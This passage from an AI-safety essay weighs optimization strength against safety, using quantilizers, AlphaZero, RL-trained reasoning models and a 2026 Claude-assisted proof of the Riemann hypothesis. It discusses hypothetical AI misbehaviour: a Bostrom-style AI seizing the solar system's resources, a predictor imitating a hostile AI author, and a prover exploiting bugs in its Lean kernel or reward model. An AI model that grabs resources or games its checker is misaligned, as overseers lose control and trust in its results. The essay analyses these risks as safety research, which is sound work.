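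Another participant objected that somebody has to check the plans. If judging one takes ten hours of thought, finding a single good plan among a hundred million would take about 100,000 years. (The rarity under discussion was one in ten billion, which would take about 11 million years.) The reply was that a learner does not have to wait for a complete success. In a well-known experiment, people taught a simulated robot to do a backflip just by saying which of two attempts looked more like a backflip.

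Graded feedback does avoid the waiting time, as the reply says, and reinforcement learning depends on it, but the search still needs a scorer. At 7 bits, a person can read a hundred plans and choose one without a proxy. At 33 bits, an automated scorer has to do most of the judging, and unless it is as reliable as a person would be, the search is subject to the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Best-of-n and quantilizers are also predictable because they cap how much more likely a particular output can become, and learning step by step removes that cap.

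Even with the cap, the multiplier on rare disasters is about 100 at 7 bits and about ten billion at 33. The guarantee weakens by a factor of two with each bit, so for a disaster that starts with a one-in-a-million probability, it stops limiting the probability at about 20 bits.

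## AlphaZero and reasoning models: superhuman skill with and without human data

Best-of-n programs and quantilizers can only choose among answers that their base distribution contains. If superhuman answers are almost absent from that distribution, a system must move far from the human prior to give them reliably, and it then loses the guarantees that come from staying close. How far it must move is an open question, and both AlphaZero and reasoning models are relevant to it. AlphaZero, a game-playing program that DeepMind announced in 2017, learned without any human games. Reasoning models, language models that write out long chains of thought before they answer, start from an enormous body of human text.

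### Chess from random play

AlphaZero has great search power and no prior learned from human data. It is narrow in every sense, and its autonomy is limited to choosing legal moves. Its training episodes end with the game, and it doesn't optimize for anything that happens afterward.

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave AlphaZero the rules of each game and no other knowledge of how to play. For any position, its neural network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Before each move, AlphaZero runs a tree search through many possible continuations, favouring moves to which the network assigns a high probability, that have led to good positions, and that it has rarely tried. It then chooses a move according to how often the search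 visited each one.

AlphaZero plays both sides of each game. Training then adjusts the network so that its predicted results come closer to the actual results and its move probabilities come closer to the search's choices. The search usually finds better moves than the network would on its own, so training on those choices improves the network, which in turn improves the next search.

Starting from random moves, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, after four hours of training on thousands of specialized chips. In a match of 100 games at a minute per move, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. The same method produced superhuman players of Go and shogi (Japanese chess), but each game needed its own network. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess can't play Go well.

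AlphaZero learned without human data, but during training it discovered each of the 12 most popular human openings and played them often. A system can therefore develop some human-like behaviour without training on human data.

### Search effort and search power

In their chess match, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 70 million. These figures measure search effort, the number of options a system examines, whereas search power depends only on how good the result is. If both programs had picked positions at random, Stockfish's 875-fold advantage would have been worth almost 10 bits of selection. Stockfish still lost the match, because AlphaZero's network directed its search to the more promising lines of play.

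A chess position has about 30 legal moves. If only one is good enough at each of 40 turns, getting all 40 right takes 196 bits of selection compared with playing legal moves at random. At 20 bits, the quantilizer's guarantee no longer limits the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster.

AlphaZero was harmless even at superhuman strength because no sequence of chess moves hurts anyone, so stronger optimization could not make a harmful outcome more likely. Its score also measured the actual goal rather than a proxy, since the rules of chess define winning exactly. Defenders of the tradeoff argument can accept all this, because playing chess is not a transformative capability and they are concerned with plans that act on the world. But AlphaZero does refute the short version of the argument, in which strong optimization of any kind is unsafe.

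### Skill stored in the network

A program can also do its searching in advance. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 10 million human games and had Stockfish evaluate every legal move in every position, about 15 billion evaluations. On a single machine this would have taken 8,864 days. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict the evaluations. To play, the network rates each legal move once and the program picks the highest-rated one, without looking further ahead.

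In fast games against people on the website Lichess, the program reached an Elo rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. (On the Elo scale, a lead of 400 points means an expected score of about 91%.) Against other programs it reached only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament with AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same ideas:

| Program | Elo without tree search | Elo with tree search |
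|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |
| Network of Ruoss and colleagues | 2299 | (not used) |

Tree search adds 440 to 480 points to both AlphaZero and Leela, but Leela's network without search is nearly as strong as AlphaZero with it. Ruoss and colleagues' network solved 95.4% of puzzles, and AlphaZero with search solved 95.6%. *Stop Regressing* (2024) also found that a network without search could match AlphaZero with search on puzzles.

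Memorization can't explain this, since barely 1% of the puzzle positions were in the training data. The program played without search, with one small exception. When several moves all looked certain to win, Stockfish chose among them, because otherwise the program sometimes switched between plans and failed to finish the game.

A rule that limited how many positions a program may examine per move would therefore not limit its search power, because the search may have taken place during training. The same is true of a language model that answers immediately. Ruoss and colleagues point out that their method has a ceiling, because a network that imitates a stronger player is unlikely to do much better than that player. Their network did not match Stockfish's strength. AlphaZero's training had no such ceiling, because each search improved on the network it started from.

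### Training on checkable answers

Reasoning models have broad knowledge from human text, but the reinforcement learning that makes them good at reasoning has often covered little besides mathematics and code. In the experiments below, they have almost no autonomy because they only write text. Each run lasts for a single answer, which can be thousands of words long, and the training horizon ends when a program grades it.

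The training uses problems whose answers a program can check, by comparing a number with the known solution or by running code against tests. In a common version, the model writes eight answers to the same problem, and each scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The training program subtracts the average from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation. If two of the eight are right, they get about +1.73 each and the other six get about −0.58. Training then makes answers like the right ones more likely and those like the wrong ones less likely. This score is harder to exploit than a reward model's, although a model can still reach the right number through a wrong argument.

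If all eight answers are wrong, every adjusted score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this is why models often learn nothing from the hardest problems, even though they have the most to learn from them. AlphaZero avoided this because its opponent was always exactly as strong as it was, so it won some games even as a beginner. A language model needs another source of early successes, which human text provides.

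### What the base model could already do

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether this training teaches models to solve new problems or only makes them more reliable at problems they could already solve. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* per attempt, it succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. A model with a 1% success rate per attempt therefore has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts.

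Researchers compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning, using math, programming and image-based problems. The trained versions solved clearly more problems when given one attempt, but the base models solved more when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of problems, the largest base model solved about 9 percentage points more than its trained version at 128 attempts. In another run, training raised the one-attempt score from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the score at 256 attempts.

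Yue and colleagues read the chains of thought to check whether the base model had reached its correct answers by lucky guesses. It had solved 25 of the hardest problems in a set of school mathematics questions, and for 24 of them at least one chain was sound. They also found that the base model gave high probability to the trained model's answers, though they tested this on only two problems. By contrast, training a model to imitate a stronger model's answers raised the share of problems solved at every number of attempts. They concluded that reinforcement learning, as then practised, did not take a model beyond what its base model could do.

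If the base model solves a problem once in 256 attempts, finding a correct solution takes 8 bits of selection. On this account, training does what sampling 256 attempts and choosing the best with a perfect checker would do, and stores the result in the network, much as the chess network stores Stockfish's evaluations.

### Longer training and harder problems

Several groups replied that the training had been too short or badly aimed. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), the ProRL project found that much longer training expanded what a model could solve on tasks where its base model did poorly, especially puzzles with letters arranged in two dimensions. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a similarly prolonged run, in which a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained for about 16,000 GPU-hours on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. Its one-attempt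 scores rose by 14.7% on mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles, but one-attempt scores don't by themselves show that Yue and colleagues were wrong.

A KL penalty can give a misleading impression of how far training has moved a model. In the NVIDIA run, the penalty kept the model close to a reference copy, but the researchers sometimes replaced that copy with a more recent one, in part because a fixed reference can penalize useful changes. The penalty therefore limited how far the model could drift between replacements, but not its total drift from the starting model.

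The clearest evidence against a fixed ceiling comes from Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe's *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026). They trained a small model from scratch on a puzzle they designed, so they knew all of its training data. The model first learned rules that replace a few letters with one, such as "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". It then had to reduce a long string to a single letter in a limited space, and on the harder puzzles the steps it had learned did not fit in that space.

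On the two hardest levels, the original model solved nothing in 1,024 attempts, but after reinforcement learning it could solve such puzzles within 16. It had learned to merge steps, for example by replacing "bae" directly with "a", which no training example had shown. The result also held for Qwen3-4B, an open language model, when it was trained to simplify logic circuits. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems at four levels of difficulty within 16 attempts, whereas before it had rarely solved any in 1,024. In 7 of 9 cases, it also correctly applied a merged rule that it had never needed in training. But the small model learned to merge steps reliably only if its earlier training had included runs of several reductions in a row, which reinforcement learning could then combine into the new procedure.

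*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why Yue and colleagues saw a decline. It tracked individual problems through training. Some that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, but a larger number that it had solved became unsolved. Most of the training went into problems that the model could already solve, which made its answers less varied. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the data, the one-attempt score rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the score at 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Training only on problems with no successes, by penalizing wrong answers, raised the score at 256 attempts above the base model's on the harder tests.

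Cai and colleagues found that ordinary training lowered the score at 256 attempts by 0.5 points on average across five models. When they added a teacher's worked solutions to about 20 problems per round, the score rose to 9.8 points above the base models'. The gain came partly from the teacher, which fits the finding that models gain new skills by imitating a stronger model.

Yue and colleagues' claim holds up well for short, ordinary training. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 problems that a small model got right only after training, and the base model solved every one within 64 attempts. The claim has failed as a general limit. However, all of these models are small by current standards, and the experiments don't show how much of a leading model's skill was already within reach of its base model.

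The two sides may also disagree less than their wording suggests. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a chain of reasoning falls exponentially with its length. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 100-step argument about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99%, it succeeds more than one time in three. The improvement makes a solution that was practically out of reach common, without adding any new step. This change corresponds to a distance of about 0.1 bits per step, or 10 bits for the whole argument.

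### The shortest way to a right answer

If a base model solves a problem with probability *p*, a model that always solves it must be at least log₂(1/*p*) bits away from the base model. For a problem that the base model solves once in 256 attempts, the minimum is 8 bits, regardless of the answer's length. Similarly, a model that always lands in the top 1/1,024 of the base model's answers must be at least 10 bits away. A model reaches the minimum for a problem by giving only the base model's right answers, in their original proportions.

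*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that, under idealized conditions and with a reward of only 0 or 1, reinforcement learning converges to the fully successful policy closest to the starting model, among those the model can represent. Intuitively, the model learns from its own attempts, so it strengthens solutions it already sometimes gives, whereas imitation can pull it toward any solution someone else wrote.

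They tested this with a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, chemistry and tool use, and with a robot-control model on picking up a can. They trained each model by reinforcement learning, without a KL penalty, and separately by imitation. At similar skill on the new task, the models trained by imitation had lost much more of their earlier abilities than those trained by reinforcement learning. The KL divergence from the original model, averaged over the *original* model's outputs, predicted this loss almost perfectly in a toy task with images of digits (R² of 0.96) and fairly well in the language models (0.71). In the toy task, the KL direction defined earlier, which averages over the trained model's outputs, did nearly as well (0.93).

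For the toy task, Shenfeld and colleagues also calculated the closest perfect solution and trained a network to imitate it. That network forgot even less than the one trained by reinforcement learning, which suggests that forgetting depends on closeness rather than on the training method. They did not test this on the largest models.

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moves much further from the base model than best-of-n does. This is compatible with the finding that reinforcement learning can stay closer to the base model than imitation of outside answers does.

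### A hundred nats

Small shifts at each token (a word or part of a word) add up over a long answer. If a reasoning model differs from its base model by 0.01 nats per token and writes 10,000 tokens, the total difference is 100 nats, or about 144 bits. If all of that difference came from selection, matching it with best-of-n would take roughly 10⁴³ answers.

A 144-bit divergence from the base model may involve no selection at all. Suppose that at 144 points in the answer, the base model picks between two equally good wordings by a coin flip, and the trained model always picks the same one. Those choices add up to 144 bits, but the answer is no better. Solving a problem that the base model solved once in 256 attempts needs only 8 bits. The same divergence can look negligible when reported as 0.01 nats per token and enormous when reported as 144 bits for the whole answer.

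The differences are also spread very unevenly across tokens. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared a 32-billion-parameter base model with two versions trained by reinforcement learning. It measured the differences with Jensen–Shannon divergence, a relative of KL divergence that can't exceed 1 bit. Training had changed almost nothing at more than 83% of token positions in one version and 98% in the other. The team then had the base model answer mathematics competition problems, substituting the trained model's choice wherever the two differed strongly. About 38 effective substitutions per answer raised accuracy from 8% to 25%, matching the trained version. For the stronger version, 280 substitutions raised it to 44%.

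The reverse also worked. A few dozen of the base model's word choices were enough to ruin the weaker trained version's answers. Most of those choices looked reasonable, so readers can't easily tell which differences in wording affect the result.

Distance in probability also differs from novelty. A base model asked to add two long numbers may well write a sum that nobody has ever written down, at no distance from the prior. Similarly, a proof of an open conjecture could be new to mathematics even if each of its steps is quite probable.

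So superhuman skill does require departing from the base model, by at least log₂(1/*p*) bits for each problem, where *p* is the base model's chance of solving it. If a base model would produce a certain proof once in 10³⁰ attempts, the minimum is about 100 bits. Nobody can measure such a small *p* by sampling, because it would take about 10³⁰ samples.

### Predicting an AI author

Cohen and colleagues argued that a system can stay close to a model of people and still behave less like people. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, describes another way this could happen, with a powerful AI that only predicts text. A user could give it the opening of an excellent research paper and let it write the rest. To get better work, the user has to describe a better paper, and therefore a less likely one. The worry is that the most likely author of work beyond any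 human's ability is an AI, so the model would predict what that AI would write. If the predicted author is a hostile AI, the text could be hostile too.

Some invented numbers show how fast this could happen. Suppose a predictor assigns a 1% probability to a paper in some field having an AI author. Human and AI authors are equally likely to write an ordinary paper, so the probability stays at 1% for an ordinary paper. If the request is instead for a paper so good that only one human paper in a million reaches that level, but one AI paper in ten does, the probability of an AI author rises to 99.9%. This happens because the request selects a different part of the predictor's base distribution, which is itself unchanged.

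*Conditioning Predictive Models* weighs this risk against the benefits, because every request for more adds some of it. It argues that asking for a good outcome can still be much better than just hoping for one, provided the predictor assigns a probability well below 50% to a hostile superintelligence already existing.

The argument may also apply to reasoning models, even though nobody prompts them with the opening of a brilliant paper. Shenfeld and colleagues describe the perfect solution closest to the base model, which is the base model's own distribution with the wrong answers removed. If most of the right answers to a very hard problem come from the part of the distribution that imitates AI authors, reinforcement learning will strengthen that part. The merged steps that Abdulsalam and colleagues found suggest another route, in which the model combines ordinary human methods into better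 ones without imitating an imagined author.

Researchers could test which of these happens by collecting a base model's right and wrong answers to increasingly difficult problems. They could check whether a larger share of the right answers reads as the work of an AI as difficulty rises, or whether the model's internal activity increasingly represents an AI author. A rising share would support the argument, especially if habits typical of misbehaving AIs in fiction or the news appeared along with the skill. A share that stayed flat even on problems beyond what people can solve would count against it. So would a model that responded to requests for superhuman work with ordinary human work, although such a model would be of little use for transformative research.

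## The proof of the Riemann hypothesis: strong search in a closed domain

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. As Williams (2026) retells the scenario in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the AI turns the solar system into computing hardware to get as much power as possible for the task. The real proof came on 20 November 2026 from Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, and Claude, the company's language model, and it involved no such takeover of resources.

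The search power behind the proof was very high. Claude also had broad knowledge, but it acted only on mathematics and Alpöge steered it, so its breadth of action and autonomy were low. The work took about six weeks, on a problem that people had failed to solve for 167 years, and nothing suggests that Claude aimed at anything beyond the proof. Its distance from the human prior is unknown.

Formal proof is a closed domain because the permitted moves and the test for success are fully specified, as in chess. AlphaZero could only play its game, whereas Claude can write about chemistry, politics and its own developers. The proof is therefore evidence about whether a general system stays harmless when it searches very hard in a closed domain, a question AlphaZero could not settle.

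### What people predicted

In their 2021 dialogue, Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about how separate mathematical skill is from other skills. Ngo imagined training an AI purely to prove theorems, perhaps with one system setting problems and another solving them. His intuition was that it could become far better than people at proofs without having goals about the outside world. Yudkowsky thought this intuition came from not knowing what proving theorems involves. People do mathematics with brains that evolved for chipping stone tools and dealing with each other, so an AI that reasons well enough about theorems might also be good at making tools and manipulating people.

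Yudkowsky makes the same point by comparing driving red cars with driving blue cars, two tasks that have nearly everything in common. People trying to build a system that drives only red cars could at best get one that can drive blue cars but refuses to. He also pointed to GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model that could do many kinds of task, even though the economist Robin Hanson had expected each domain to need its own training. Ngo drew a different lesson from GPT-3, which could do a fair amount of reasoning while hardly behaving like an agent.

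Yudkowsky allowed for an exception. A "shallow" system might prove a theorem only slightly beyond human reach, such as the ABC conjecture in number theory. It would memorize a huge number of proof patterns and search deeply, without grasping mathematics as abstractly as people do. He was not sure this would work, but his view of intelligence did not rule it out. Ngo had in mind a more ambitious system that understands mathematics better than people do and may understand little else.

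In *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, Raemon (2022) wrote that most plans likely to cure cancer would involve acquiring resources. In the comments, Ngo proposed replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks: winning a chess game against a grandmaster, writing a Shakespeare-level poem, solving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company, founding a ten-trillion-dollar company, taking over the USA, solving the alignment problem and taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure for every task, yet it clearly fails for chess. Ngo guessed that it also fails for the Riemann hypothesis, and he was willing to concede that it holds for taking over the galaxy. He asked what makes the tasks in between so different from chess.

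The commenter DaemonicSigil suggested that safety depends mostly on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Chess is easy and isolated. Starting a billion-dollar company is hard and not isolated, so it probably takes a dangerous system. The Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, so a safe system can probably solve it. Ngo asked why danger should begin at that level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level, and DaemonicSigil replied that nobody knows the exact threshold.

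DaemonicSigil split optimization strength in two and used the split to make a prediction. In this scheme, difficulty corresponds roughly to search power, and isolation to low autonomy and narrow breadth of action.

In 2024, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland said that he would not want to meet an AI able to prove the hypothesis, and that mathematicians' jobs would then be the least of our problems (recalled in Häggström, 2026, *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*). Two years later, he was among the first people to check the proof.

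### From 6 October to 16 November

Bernhard Riemann's 1859 hypothesis concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) gives a simple version. If each whole number *x* were prime with probability 1/ln *x*, we would expect about 78,627 primes up to a million. The true number is 78,498, about 130 fewer. According to the hypothesis, this error never grows much faster than the square root of the upper limit, which is 1,000 for a million.

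AI first proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) singles out this proof from the several hundred AI results in mathematics that OpenAI announced on 6 October 2026. The weaker version allows an error of around 10¹⁴ in the estimated number of primes up to 10¹⁶, whereas the full hypothesis allows only around 10⁸ (ignoring factors that grow slowly). Mathematicians had long expected that a proof would need new concepts, but this one relied on hidden connections between old ones.

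*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from a short note by Alpöge about his work. The note's timeline starts with an OpenAI announcement on 6 October and ends on 16 November with a proof of the generalized hypothesis, which covers a wider family of functions. Alpöge and Claude began with a simplified toy setting, in which two quite different ideas together gave an easy proof of a weaker, related statement. Alpöge then found a full-scale situation that resembled the toy one.

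The next step adapted a method by Sergei Stepanov, who had proved an analogue of the hypothesis for a different kind of number system. Stepanov's method uses polynomials that have the same root many times over. For example, (*x* − 3)² has the root 3 twice, and differentiating reveals the repetition. Whole numbers can't be differentiated, so the method had no obvious equivalent for ordinary primes. Alpöge and Claude replaced the repeated roots with a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn a function with one kind of symmetry into a function with another kind. Each lift takes the place of one repetition. For a sum over the primes up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of √*X* lifts, which means a thousand lifts for primes up to a million. Alpöge expected that suggestion to astonish other mathematicians.

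Alpöge says he chose the direction and Claude far outpaced him near the end. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that Alpöge had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. The number theorist who blogs as Persiflage could not tell how much of the success came from Alpöge's skill with AI and how much from better models and more computing power, but guessed "surely some of both" (*Initial Thoughts on RH*, 2026).

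In August 2026 Anthropic had a research version of Claude try to settle the hypothesis. Claude failed but found a different new result, offered to write it up and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Alpöge was one of the two mathematicians who checked it. The attempt in the autumn succeeded with an expert steering, which suggests that the steering helped. But the comparison is rough, because OpenAI had published its results between the two attempts and Claude may also have improved.

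Other work in the same period needed much less guidance. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that *Quanta* contrasted Alpöge's months of repeated, expert-guided work with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. The low autonomy in Alpöge's project therefore doesn't show that strong mathematical search requires a person at every step.

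### How a computer checks a proof

Alpöge released 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. He did not publish an ordinary paper because the prose version he had drafted with Claude ran to more than 250,000 pages.

A proof written for people skips steps that an expert can fill in, but in Lean every step has to follow from a rule that a computer can apply. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, one writes the numbers as 2*m* and 2*n*, adds them to get 2*m* + 2*n*, and rewrites this as 2(*m* + *n*). A small program called the kernel confirms that each step follows from the rules. If one step replaced 2*m* + 2*n* with 2*mn*, the kernel would reject the proof. The check requires no understanding of why the proof works, and its result doesn't depend on whether the proof came from a person, a language model or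 a random process.

Acceptance by one kernel does not quite settle the matter. Eight days before Alpöge's release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted four questions to ask about any proof in Lean. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which appeared the day after the release, answers all four:

1. *Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean?* An author who quietly redefined "prime" could prove something easy. In this case the statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
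2. *Does the code compile?* Dozens of people compiled it without errors.
3. *Does the code prove that statement?* Two independent tools compared the final theorem with the one in Mathlib and found them identical.
4. *Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in the kernel?* Several independently written checkers accepted it.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a second kernel separately checked all 175,187 files, containing nearly 1.5 million declarations, and found no errors. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter than the original. Six kernels had accepted it by the next day.

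Buzzard's fourth question matters beyond mathematics because the kernel is the scorer for an AI that writes proofs. Gao and colleagues found that search against a reward model eventually exploits its errors, and a system could exploit a kernel's errors in the same way. Aaronson notes that past bugs in Lean's kernel allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit the remaining problems. He saw no sign that this had happened here. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in bugs found in Lean's checkers during 2026, when AI models became very good at finding them. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit one unless asked to.

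One defence is to use several checkers. If three checkers each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of accepting a particular false proof, the chance that all three would accept it would be one in a billion. But a flaw in Lean's underlying logic could make all three accept it. Breitner therefore wrote a checker, con-leche, that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is sound. Nobody can write a similar proof for a reward model, because nobody has an exact definition of a good answer.

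The files themselves also had to be safe, because Lean files are programs and could in principle run malicious code on the computer of anyone who compiled them. The Lean and Mathlib communities ran the kernel checks on an inert export of the proof, which such code could not reach. Maier reports that volunteers also compiled the files on a system with no access to the network or the rest of the machine.

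All of this shows that the proof is correct, but two days after the release, nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from end to end. Rubinstein links to a 265-page guide written with three AI systems, but the guide still relies on thirteen hypotheses it does not prove.

Yudkowsky's objection to having people vet an AI's plans doesn't apply to this kind of checking. In formal mathematics, an AI can be much stronger than the people who check its work, because they can rely on the kernel without having to foresee or even understand anything. No kernel can check a plan to found a company or cure a disease, so people would have to judge its effects some other way.

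### A closed task and a general system

Giving an AI a closed task does not by itself confine it to that task. In the 2022 thread, Mowshowitz pointed out that a person ordered to be good at chess would get a copy of Stockfish instead of learning the game, and would acquire resources if they had to beat AlphaZero. A chess program does neither, because its programmers can describe the whole space in which it searches and give it no access to anything else. Another commenter added that an arbitrarily powerful optimizer whose only goal was to beat a grandmaster might drug its opponent.

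In Bostrom's scenario, the mathematical problem is also closed, but the AI working on it can reach the whole solar system. The AI causes damage because it is highly autonomous, its span of concern is unlimited, and it has enough search power in engineering to build the hardware.

Ngo agreed with most of this but said it did not answer his question, which was how agentic the *first* AI able to do a given task would be. An extremely capable agent may misbehave on almost any task, including chess, but that is little evidence about the weakest system that could do the job. For the Riemann hypothesis, the first such AI turned out to be a general language model guided by an expert. Ngo had guessed about right for this task, although the system was much broader than the theorem prover he had imagined a few months earlier.

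In another comment in the thread, Garrett Baker argued for stricter safety conditions. People must either specify the goal completely within the environment that the AI can model, or verify that its proposed actions will not have disastrous consequences. In the first case, they would also have to keep the AI from inferring that a wider world exists. Claude knows that one exists, so ignorance of it can't explain why the project was safe. The explanation must lie in what Claude could do, what it tended to do, or both, and the proof alone does not show which.

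The search power is hard to quantify because nobody knows how likely a default process would be to produce *any* valid proof. The shorter version by Sernau and colleagues shows only that success was less improbable than a length of 17 million lines would suggest.

The proof's distance from the human prior is just as uncertain. Torres reports that *Quanta* quoted a number theorist as saying the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, so its ingredients are largely human. The chain of √*X* lifts surprised Alpöge, but that does not show it was improbable under the base model.

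### Does the skill extend to other domains?

After the announcement, Yudkowsky compared the result to a private company producing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. That is well short of weapons grade, but the same production line might be able to produce that too. In the post that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky argues that the methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including "make AI better at making AI".

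Yudkowsky also explains why this proof should count for more than earlier ones. When an AI solves a famous problem, it may be one that happened to be easy for AI, and nobody hears about the failures. This selection effect is weaker for the Riemann hypothesis, because people had named it in advance as a warning sign. One reply was that a problem solved sooner than expected may have been easier than expected. Häggström recounts that Nate Soares of MIRI accepted this, but added that finding much more efficient AI algorithms might then be easier than expected too.

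Williams takes Yudkowsky's reading seriously but offers another, in which the kind of intelligence that proved the hypothesis may not generalize far beyond abstract domains such as mathematics and coding. AI models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast.

The two readings overlap more than they seem to. AI research is largely mathematics and code, so it may well fall inside the domain where Williams expects the skill to hold. Williams notes that the work resembles the mathematical optimization that makes AI models more capable. A system that is hopeless at weddings could still speed up AI research, the outcome that most worries Yudkowsky and Häggström.

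Strong search is also harder to apply to AI research than to formal proof. A kernel can check a proof exactly, while a training experiment takes computing time and produces a noisy result on a benchmark, which is itself a proxy. The methods behind the proof should work best on the parts of AI research with quick and reliable tests, such as making code run faster, and should help less where nobody has a good test, such as deciding whether a new system is safe.

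The proof didn't cleanly test either of Yudkowsky's 2021 claims. He described a shallow system that would learn proofs through self-play, whereas Claude had learned from human text and already had many skills outside mathematics. The proof's enormous length and wide use of known results fit his description, but Sernau's version suggests that much of the length was unnecessary, and the chain of √*X* lifts looks more like insight than memorized patterns. It is also unclear how far beyond human reach the theorem was. Alessandro Masullo had written a 940-page draft proof without AI, though Mowshowitz reports that Masullo himself said it was far from ready.

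The red-car argument is that training a system for one skill also gives it others. To test this, researchers would have to train a system on mathematics alone and then see what else it could do. Claude's training covered a great deal besides mathematics, so its other abilities don't show that mathematical skill produced them. Claude shows that a system can have both breadth and mathematical strength, but not whether one could have the strength without the breadth, as Ngo hoped.

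Forecasters also did badly. Days before the proof, the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was that someone would settle the hypothesis in 2035, and the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050. These forecasts of search power were off by 9 and 24 years, even though the domain has an exact test of success. Forecasts of when AI will be able to do something dangerous usually lack even a clear definition of success, so they deserve at least as much doubt.

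### Weak evidence of safety

DaemonicSigil's prediction came true, in that the problem was hard and isolated, and no disaster followed. How reassuring this is depends on which theory of danger it is evidence against.

Suppose there are three theories. Under the first, any AI able to prove the Riemann hypothesis has, say, a 50% chance of causing a disaster during the project, whatever its owners allow it to do. Under the second, such an AI is dangerous only if it can act for long periods without approval. Under the third, it is not dangerous. If the project ends without a disaster, the odds of the first theory against each of the others halve, but the odds between the second and third stay the same because both predicted that outcome. Most of the worry about advanced AI is closer to the second theory; the AI in Bostrom's example, for instance, was free to rebuild the solar system.

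Even for systems exactly like this one, a single project is a small sample. It would end without disaster 99% of the time if the risk were 1%, and still 80% of the time if the risk were 20%.

A safe result, unlike an accident, applies only to systems that are no higher on any of the five quantities. The Riemann project therefore provides some evidence about weaker or more confined mathematical systems, but hardly any about an agent with the same mathematical skill that also has internet access, a budget and several weeks without supervision.

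### When a correct answer is dangerous

DaemonicSigil's second factor, isolation from the world, can apply to the search or to the answer. In cryptography, the search can be isolated even if the answer's effects are not. Much encryption depends on certain calculations taking too long to carry out, such as recovering two large primes from their product. An AI looking for a faster method works in a closed domain. It needs no network access, and people can easily check its answer by multiplying the primes. But anyone who learns the method may be able to read other people's messages.

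Anthropic and OpenAI have already faced a milder form of this problem. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) addressed weaknesses the companies had found and reported to the US government. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, but they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

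The proof of the Riemann hypothesis did not need such precautions. Mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true, so anyone could already use it in a calculation. A weakness in a cipher, by contrast, is dangerous because people have been relying on the cipher being secure.

In 2021 Ngo suggested that solving intellectual problems is safer than achieving outcomes in the world. Yudkowsky replied that every output of an AI has effects in the world, and that some intellectual problems are close to dangerous strategies. He was right about cryptography, where the danger comes from search power and from what people do with the result, so reducing the AI's autonomy does not remove it. Keeping the answer secret helps only until someone with a similar model rediscovers it.

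## Training on many kinds of task: breadth and reward-seeking

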